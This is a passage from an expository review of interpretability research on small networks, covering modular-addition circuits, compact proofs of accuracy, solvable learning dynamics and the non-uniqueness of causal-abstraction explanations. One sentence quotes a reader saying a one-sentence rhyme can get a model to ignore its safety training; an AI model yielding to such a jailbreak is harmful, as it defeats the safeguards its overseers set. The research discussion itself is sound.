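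Both networks gave the right answer for every pair, but their output scores could still distinguish them, because distance irrelevance is calculated from the outputs alone. Many networks fitted neither algorithm. Both algorithms need circles, and by Zhong and colleagues' strict standard only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers had them. The figure was at most 12 per cent for transformers with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

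### One description for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they looked, describing both as approximations of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any number below 91. Of the numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17 and so on), only 10 also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

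A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors, so the theorem cannot apply exactly. But each neuron is active only for numbers that are near one another on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. One circle narrows the answer to a group of neighbours. Numbers have different neighbours on other circles, and the right answer is the number that fits best across all of them.

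The evidence for this account comes from many more networks than the earlier studies examined. In Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs, the input to most first-layer neurons is the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on a and the other on b. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves of this form generally left accuracy unchanged. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

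The theory also implies that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to McCracken and colleagues' formula, six random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give a 95 per cent chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. The trained networks did show logarithmic growth. This growth is better evidence for the theory than the cosets are, because any neuron that responds to a wave would be active for some group of neighbours even if the theory were wrong.

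One-layer MLPs that receive the numbers in raw form, without a learned representation, are an exception that the theory does not explain. The number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a learned representation reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and examined the inputs to the neurons. In both, the inputs for a given frequency formed a disc, as the Pizza algorithm requires. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, and the standard and fixed-attention versions were almost indistinguishable.

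Their explanation is that each neuron treats the two inputs alike, so it receives only combinations of cos a + cos b and sin a + sin b, where a and b are the inputs' angles. These sums are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. The exception was an MLP that received the two numbers through separate connections. Its neurons kept all four coordinates, cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b, which trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both shapes as members of one family.

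If attention does not multiply the coordinates, the neurons must do it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that they can, using a network in which each ReLU neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and the output weights are also suitable waves. As the number of neurons grows, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1. The proof uses hand-chosen weights, so by itself it shows how a network could add, in Craver's sense, rather than how a trained one does.

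The accounts agree on the circles, the use of several frequencies and a score that peaks at the right answer. They differ on whether the neurons receive a disc or a torus, how many frequencies there are, and how much the scores depend on the distance between the inputs. In the networks that *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines, distance irrelevance is between 0.976 and 0.990, which is even more Clock-like than Zhong and colleagues' Clock. But the torus networks also have scores that hardly depend on distance, so Clock-like scores do not prove that attention is adding angles.

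The same work warns against judging circuits by how well they fit. The Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial scores generated by the Pizza formula, and vice versa. A researcher who tried only one formula could easily mistake a good fit for the right mechanism.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are "the same algorithm" depends partly on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of points in the same order but store their lists differently. The two explanations agree at that level, but someone planning to alter the attention heads would still need to know whether the multiplication happens there.

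### Compact proofs

A circuit could also help prove how accurate a network is. Running all 12,769 input pairs is easy and gives the exact accuracy, but with ten numbers to add instead of two, there would be more than 10²⁰ inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible.

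They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, rather than to do modular addition. This task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network had one attention head and no MLP. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest dominated, and the head copied the number that got the most attention.

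A proof can use this structure to cover many inputs at once. For the input (12, 40, 7, 25), the researchers showed that the network must be right if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain the largest number (40), the last number (25) and at most one other. This leaves hundreds of thousands of inputs to check instead of millions, and the structure of the attention head reduces the work further. Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism and assume the worst case for whatever they leave unexplained.

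| Method | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Explanations that matched the network more closely also gave better guarantees. One class of proof assumed that attention depends only on the size of a number, and it worked better on networks where this was closer to true. A compact proof therefore measures what a circuit explanation adds. If two explanations lead to proofs of equal length, the one that guarantees more accuracy has captured more of what the network does.

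These guarantees are weak for practical purposes. A bound of 95.3 per cent allows almost 790,000 wrong answers without identifying any of them. 3,000 random tests without a mistake would give 95 per cent confidence that the accuracy is at least 99.9 per cent. A proof offers certainty, but its bound would have to be much tighter to rule out rare failures.

This is harder for larger networks. Small unexplained errors pass from one component to the next, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of them, even though in practice they mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying several components separately could make the guarantee worthless. They suspect that why such errors stay small often has no short explanation. They acknowledge that their proofs led to no new kind of insight.

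Yip and colleagues later extended the approach to modular addition, and Wu and colleagues applied it to related mathematical operations. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs as a general test, in which a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns the accuracy it can guarantee. This test is one of several criteria for choosing between explanations. It applies only where someone can state exactly what counts as a correct output, which is easy for addition but much harder for a conversation.

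### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use cases like modular addition to support their Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour that researchers can extract and understand. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle, whose answers we believe only because of its track record. In their view, a network that generalises has learned regularities in its training data, and its internal structure reflects them. A network that memorises or relies on faulty rules of thumb may contain no such structure.

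Modular addition fits this view well. The circles formed as the network moved from memorising to generalising, and removing them destroyed its ability to add. Modular addition is weaker support for the idea that a network contains one explanation that researchers can extract. Researchers agreed early on about the circles, but they still disagree about which layer does the multiplication, even though they can read every weight in these networks.

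Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

Modular multiplication is a good example in its favour. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained to multiply used all the frequencies about equally, and did not attempt a full interpretation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the wrong kind of Fourier transform. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. With a modulus of 5, the powers of 2 are 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3 (since 8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5). Multiplying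 3 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 2¹ = 2. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

The example also shows why the principle is hard to test. In 2024 the multiplication networks would have looked like evidence against it, and someone who believes the principle can always answer a failure by saying that nobody has tried the right description yet. The successes come mostly from tasks with a known mathematical structure, where researchers had a good idea of what to look for, and nobody has a similar list of candidate algorithms for a task like writing an essay.

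Similar circles appear in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds them in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, when it answers questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. Llama does ordinary decimal addition on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, rather than using the 24-hour circle that the small networks would suggest. It uses the same mechanism for months and weekdays. The earlier work helped researchers recognise the circles, but they had to examine Llama itself to find out which ones it uses.

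*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that this shared machinery is a reason to trust Llama on sums it has not seen, as long as the same circuit still controls its answers. Researchers can check that condition by ablating the circuit on new kinds of question, but each check covers only the questions they try.

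## Equations of learning: theories that derive features instead of listing them

Researchers found the circles in modular addition by reverse-engineering trained networks, much as Kepler found his ellipses by working through records of Mars's positions. Newton later derived those ellipses from an equation of motion. Neural networks also have an equation of motion, because training changes every weight by a known rule. In a few simple cases, theorists have solved this equation, or proved what its best solutions look like, and so derived features from the training process.

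### A network simple enough to solve

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the equation for a network with one middle layer and no ReLU or similar function. Each layer of such a network only multiplies and adds, so two layers can't compute anything that one layer couldn't. Learning is still complicated, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

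The same three researchers later applied the solution to how children learn about living things. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly larger version of their example, all four grow, the canary and salmon move, the oak and rose have roots, and each has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The network receives an item's name and has to output its properties.

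These facts form a table of ones and zeros with seven rows and four columns. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits any such table into *modes*. A mode is a pattern across the items, such as animals versus plants, together with the properties that go with it. Its strength, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for.

A mode reaches the output through both layers, so its strength in the network, a, is the product of a weight in each layer. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other weight and to the error that remains. For two weights of equal size, this gives

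τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

and the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Here t is the training time, a₀ is the small strength the mode starts with, e is the constant 2.718, and τ (tau) sets the timescale, which is longer when the learning rate is lower. The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. If every mode starts at 0.001, the formula gives these times:

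| Mode | Strength in the data | Time to reach half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.5τ |

The network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones, and the order follows from the data. It also makes temporary mistakes. Its output for "a salmon can fly", where 1 means true and 0 means false, reaches 0.38 at about 2.6τ before falling back to zero. The output rises because the network by then mostly separates animals from plants but hardly separates salmon from canaries, and half the animals in the table fly. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones.

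A single-layer network never makes this mistake, because all its modes approach full strength at the same rate. Both networks end up giving the same outputs, but someone who watched those outputs during training could tell which network had a middle layer.

The formula is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated, the learning rate is tiny and the starting weights line up with the modes. Simulations that started from small random weights came close to it. So did a network with a nonlinear middle layer, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this match probably depends on the task. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reported the same kind of stepwise learning in a six-layer linear network under several training methods.

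The theory does not determine what individual neurons do. Rotating the activity of the middle layer, and undoing the rotation in the next layer, leaves every output and every learning curve unchanged. Each trained network has a direction that separates animals from plants, but that direction can involve any mixture of neurons. The mixture depends on the arbitrary starting weights, so a researcher who labelled one neuron "the animal neuron" could not expect the same neuron to play that role in a network trained from different weights.

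### Why training favours periodic features

Many sets of weights can add correctly modulo 113, so the fact that networks keep learning waves needs an explanation. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive the waves from a single principle. The margin on one input is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score, and a network's margin is the smallest of these over all inputs. Larger weights increase every score, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. Training with a very slight penalty on large weights favours the network with the largest margin for a given total weight size.

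Morwani and colleagues consider a network with one middle layer in which each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the total. Squaring a sum of two waves produces several terms, including the product of the waves, which is used in the trigonometric identities for adding angles. A neuron has three lists of weights, one for a, one for b and one for the possible answers. Morwani and colleagues split each list into waves and prove that a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum with one term per frequency, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three lists.

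This product is larger when a neuron specialises in one frequency. Suppose the squares of a neuron's strengths must add up to 1. If the neuron uses one frequency, each strength can be 1/√3, and the product is 0.192. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength is 1/√6, and the two products add up to 0.136. Every neuron in a network with the largest possible margin therefore uses a single frequency.

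The network as a whole must use all the frequencies. In the earlier example from Nanda and colleagues' network, the five equally weighted circles give a margin of 2.4, or 0.48 per circle. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, so the margin is 56.5, or 1.01 per circle.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The network has one middle layer, squares its inputs and has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus and is prime. For 113, that means 448 neurons.
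- It trains on every possible pair, so the theorem does not cover grokking.
- The penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares.
- The penalty is vanishingly small, and training finds the best possible solution.

Morwani and colleagues trained networks to check the result. With squaring neurons and the cubic penalty, almost all of each neuron's strength was at one frequency, all the frequencies appeared, and the margin approached the calculated maximum. With ReLU neurons and the ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency typically had about 90 per cent of a neuron's strength, so the theorem's prediction held only approximately outside its assumptions.

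The theorem's prediction fails more clearly for Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used five frequencies instead of 56. But the theorem may explain why one-layer networks that receive the numbers in raw form use about p/2 frequencies, where p is the modulus, a result that puzzled McCracken and colleagues. Those networks are much closer to the ones in the theorem, which requires (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

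Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that gets every sum right with weights spread over many frequencies, which shows that correct outputs alone do not require periodic features. The margin principle excludes this network because its margin is smaller. The same principle gives the features for two other tasks, deciding whether a chosen set of inputs contains an even or odd number of −1s and combining rearrangements of up to five objects. It therefore unifies three separate descriptions, though on a small scale.

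### The order in which features appear

The margin theorem describes where training should end. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a two-layer network gets there from very small starting weights. It divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the pattern that best matches the error the active neurons haven't yet removed. The dormant neurons grow slowly, and the total error stays nearly flat. When one grows large enough to affect the output, it joins the active ones, which adjust together, and the error drops sharply. The remaining dormant neurons then turn towards the error that is left, and the cycle repeats.

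For linear networks, this procedure gives the modes of the input-output table in order of strength, as the earlier formula does. For a simplified transformer that learns to fit straight-line relationships, it gives the directions in which the inputs vary most. For modular addition with squaring neurons, it gives the waves in order of their strength in the pattern that encodes the numbers.

Kunin and colleagues tested this last prediction with a modulus of 20 and a network of 18 neurons. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made from three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The remaining error should be proportional to the sum of the squares of the strengths not yet learned, so the three drops should remove 76, 19 and 5 per cent of the initial error. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and its progress closely followed the theory.

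The experimenter can change the order by changing the encoding, which makes this a better test than fitting a curve to a finished network. In the usual encoding, though, every frequency is equally strong, so the theory predicts no order and cannot explain why Nanda and colleagues' network learned its particular five frequencies. No one has proved in general that the procedure matches real training as the starting weights shrink to zero. Kunin and colleagues proved it for one very simple type of network, but for modular addition they assumed that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once.

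### A shape calculated before the search

Morwani's and Kunin's teams already knew that networks use waves for modular addition. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers derived a shape from theory and then looked for it inside a network.

Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C, and prints a letter at every step. It prints the letter of its current state 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, and it occasionally changes state. An observer who sees only the letters starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After an A, the observer should think there was an 80 per cent chance that the machine was in state A when it printed the letter. The observer updates the probabilities after each further letter, using Bayes's rule.

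Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, so every sequence of letters leads to a point. For some machines, the points for all sequences form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales. The shape depends only on the machine, so anyone can calculate it without training a network.

The researchers trained transformers to predict the output of such machines, recorded the residual stream at every position over all inputs, and looked for a linear projection that mapped the activity to the calculated points. For a machine called Mess3, they found a two-dimensional projection that closely resembled the predicted fractal. Prediction error tended to be lower when the shape was clearer.

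A network that predicts the next letter well needs some of this information, because the correct odds depend on how probable each hidden state is. It is more surprising that a linear projection recovers these probabilities. The projection is fitted, but it can only rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points, so it is unlikely to create a fractal when the points far outnumber the dimensions. As with the linear probes for planetary forces, though, this doesn't directly show that the network uses the information in this form.

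### Learning mechanics and its Kepler's laws

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a general theory is emerging and propose calling it learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence and compare each with methods from physics.

| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Comparison from physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases theorists can solve | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
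| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide layers | A gas of infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Neural scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Training settings with separable effects | Tuning the learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a large one | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow is turbulent |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Different image generators making nearly identical pictures from the same noise | Different materials behaving alike near a critical point |

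A neural scaling law describes how a network's error on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would multiply the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, and a hundred times as much by about 0.63.

Researchers found scaling laws by measurement, as Kepler found his laws of planetary motion, and use them to plan the training of large models. Newton's theory explained the exponent in Kepler's third law, but nobody can reliably calculate the exponents of scaling laws in advance. Proposed explanations are based on the geometry of the data, the way networks pack features together, or the structure of the task. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) takes the last approach and uses the S-shaped growth of the linear network. If a network learns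 many skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average error can still fall smoothly. Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents from first principles as the decisive test of any such theory.

Theorists have made more progress with another empirical law. A network's *sharpness* measures how strongly its error curves around its current weights. When training uses every example at each step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, where η (eta) is the learning rate, and stays there. This value is the limit for stable training when the error is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl has curvature h, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, the limit is h = 20. At h = 25, the factor is −1.5, so every step overshoots and lands further up the other side.

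Real error surfaces are not perfect bowls, and the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. This stops the sharpness from rising further. It is still unclear why the sharpness rises in the first place, except in simple cases such as deep linear networks.

### Physics, biology and particular models

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Biologists identify organs and pathways in particular organisms, while physicists look for quantitative laws that hold across many systems. Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, but accept that a mathematical theory of training would be too low-level to explain what a feature means. For instance, nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats.

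They suggest two ways the theory could help. First, theorists could test assumptions that interpretability researchers often take for granted, such as that features are directions, that particular components carry them, and that only a few matter for any one input. They could do this by working out from the data and the training rule when these assumptions should hold. Second, the theory could explain how circuits form, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. So far, interpretability research has often helped theory instead, by finding patterns, such as the waves in modular addition, that theorists then tried to explain.

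The online essay *Interpretability through two lenses* makes a similar comparison, and its author hopes for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. One reader objected that such a law would be too coarse for safety work because failures are often narrow. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, the reader argued, a theory that averages over millions of parameters will miss it. The author replied that the detail of features and circuits is useful too, and that the essay was only a call for more attention to the alternative.

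Simon and colleagues respond to a related objection, that theorists understand only systems that are primitive compared with language models. They expect a full account of large models to take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful, for example in choosing learning rates. They also expect that researchers will need to study models at several levels, including a "psychology" of what models do and want.

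Even with these replies, the objection largely holds, because nobody can yet use learning mechanics to say what a particular language model computes. Like learning mechanics, Newton's equation needs facts about the particular case, but for a planet these are a few masses, positions and velocities. For the linear network, they are the strengths of the modes, which anyone can calculate from the table of properties. For a language model, they include the structure of an enormous body of text, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems.

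### Derived and fitted features

Deriving a feature can still provide evidence that fitting it to a trained network does not. A good fit is weak evidence for a mechanism, as the overlap between the Clock and Pizza formulas showed. A derivation gives a reason to expect one solution over others with the same outputs, and it predicts what should change the features. For example, Kunin and colleagues could reorder the waves by changing the encoding. Similarly, a different letter-printing machine should produce a different shape inside a transformer.

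But a derivation applies to a real network only as far as its assumptions do. Someone who relied on Morwani and colleagues' theorem alone would expect 56 frequencies in a transformer that has five. The case for periodic features is strong because several kinds of evidence support them, including the weights, the ablations and the margin theorem. Perrin's different experiments similarly supported the same estimate of the number of molecules. The theorem is less independent than his experiments, since Morwani and colleagues knew which features they needed to derive. The belief-state fractal was derived from theory first, but it lacks the ablations that make the modular addition case convincing.

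The margin theorem also cannot settle whether the Clock or the Pizza better describes a transformer, because it concerns networks without attention. Researchers still have to examine an attention head to learn whether it multiplies the coordinates.

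## Small logic networks: many incompatible explanations of one behaviour

Researchers had to think of the Clock and the Pizza before they could look for them in a network. But if a network is small enough, a computer can list every candidate explanation and test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. They usually found many explanations that passed the field's tests perfectly but contradicted one another.

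In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. For example, the pressure and volume of a gas don't identify the number of molecules in it without its temperature. Méloux and colleagues extend the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. They call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If two incompatible explanations pass the tests, passing is not enough to show that either one is the network's mechanism.

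### Two searches of an XOR network

The main example is a network that computes XOR, or "exclusive or". It outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The first search was for circuits that could then be interpreted. A computer deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining circuit on its own. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs for which a circuit's output differs from the full network's. A circuit that computed ordinary "or" would be wrong only for (1, 1), so its error would be 0.25. In this network, 85 different circuits had an error of zero.

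To interpret a circuit, the computer assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and set a threshold for its activations. Activations above the threshold counted as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation was valid if these values always matched the gate's expected output. The average circuit had 536 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

The second search started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that implement it. One way to compute XOR is to compute P, "at least one input is 1", and Q, "the inputs are not both 1", then output 1 if both are true. To test whether some neurons carry P, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching that makes a matching change in the algorithm. In the algorithm, they copy the value of P from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source,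 P changes from 0 to 1 while Q stays at 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. If the chosen neurons carry P, copying their activations from the network's run on (1, 1) into its run on (0, 0) should make the network output 1 too.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the main example but found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

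### Larger networks and harder tasks

The number of explanations grew with the number of neurons. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 valid circuit interpretations and 8 perfect placements of an algorithm. With five neurons per layer, it had 910,000 interpretations and 3,700 placements. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. The counts of interpretations are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

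By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected a decrease because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity.

Adding random noise to the training inputs had a mixed effect, as these averages per network show.

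| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations of those circuits, in total | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Algorithms with a perfect placement | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Perfect placements, in total | 9.86 | 9.89 |

Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s did too. A search of its last few layers found 3,209 circuits with zero error. The earlier layers were too large to search, but any zero-error circuit there could be joined to any of these 3,209. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also finds competing circuits in full-sized language models, mostly when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

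Separately trained networks can also differ from one another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 networks trained to report whether a sequence has contained an odd number of 1s so far, a task that extends XOR to longer inputs. All 30 were always right. The smallest group that carried the answer, defined by a success rate above 0.9 under interchange interventions, had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

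### How many of the rivals really differ

The largest of these numbers exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. Two of them differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron, which receives signals from neurons U and V. One assigns "not U" and the other "V and not U". These gates disagree only when U and V are both 0, which does not happen on any of the four inputs. Each combination of values that never occurs can double the number of interpretations without changing how the network handles any real input.

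The 24 interpretations also differ in the meanings they assign to two neurons in the first layer. Each neuron has three activation levels, the highest when both inputs are 0, the middle when one is 1, and the lowest when both are 1. The neuron means "not both" if the dividing line is below the middle level and "neither" if the line is above it. Twelve interpretations assign "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to the second, and the other twelve swap them. A researcher could avoid the choice by saying that each neuron responds to the number of 1s, but the search allowed only gates with two values.

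The second search tried 56 formulas on the same network and found 12 perfect placements across four of them. Two of the four formulas are the other two with 0 and 1 swapped on the same neurons, so only two formulas and six placements are distinct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out more generally that one can always get another faithful description by re-expressing a variable and adjusting the steps that use it, or by adding a variable that does nothing.

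Some of the disagreement remains after this pruning. One placement puts "at least one input is 1" in the first neuron of the first layer, and another puts it in the third neuron. An engineer who wanted to change that value would change a different neuron depending on which placement they used.

### Causal abstraction

The second search applies a theory called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory for neural networks, presents it as a protection against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

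τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. The equation requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with that intervention applied.

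In a task used by psychologists, someone sees two pairs of pictures and decides whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm works out B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, and then compares them. In a network trained on this task, researchers could not find any set of neurons that corresponded to B₁ or B₂. They found both after rotating a layer's activity, which means using directions in the activity as variables instead of single neurons.

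The definition also allows translations stranger than a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and then computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four pictures. Nothing in this circuit represents whether the second pair matches, but comparing D₁ with D₂ reveals it. If the first pair matches and the answer is no, the second pair does not match. A translation can therefore supply the missing B₂, but the intervention becomes more awkward. To change B₁ while leaving B₂ alone, an experimenter has to fix D₁ and also replace the rule that produces D₂.

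### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible translation, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as with all strings of text.
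- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activity in that layer leads to that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, the kind researchers normally use. Its conditions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained transformer almost certainly meets the second condition, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

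The second condition means that different inputs always produce different activity in a layer. A complicated enough translation can therefore identify the input from the activity, run the algorithm on it and store the intermediate values as its own variables. After an experimenter swaps one of those values, the translation has to turn the result back into network activity. By the third condition, it can always produce activity that leads to the output the algorithm would give, but the translation itself has then done the algorithm's computation.

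Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations to test whether they were practical. On a small network for the matching-pairs task, rotations became much less accurate in the third layer. Non-linear translations were nearly perfect in every layer for two of the three algorithms tested. For the third, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, apparently because the translation was too small. On an untrained network, the most complex translation still exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

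Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the results were more extreme. The models had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the right answer was the recipient's name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. A non-linear translation aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. It also worked, though less well, on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

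These models do not meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the experiments cover cases that the proof does not. A model that cannot do the task is not carrying out an algorithm for it, so the translation must have supplied the computation. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect from the start. With rotations, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100 per cent only at the end of training.

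### Rocks, walls and railway maps

Philosophers found similar problems long before anyone studied circuits in neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a machine alternates between state A and state B. A rock is never in the same physical condition twice, so one can label its condition in the first second A, in the second B, in the third A and so on. Under this labelling, the rock implements the machine. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, recalls John Searle's version, in which the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor.

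The standard reply comes from Chalmers (1996), who argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that implementing a program takes more than a matching sequence of labels. The object must also be disposed to behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise, and separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. The labels on the rock don't determine what it would have done if the program had received a different input.

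Causal abstraction includes both of these requirements, since interventions create circumstances that did not otherwise arise and each variable gets its own part of the translated activity. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter's theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because it applies even to systems that meet these requirements, which were meant to exclude the rock.

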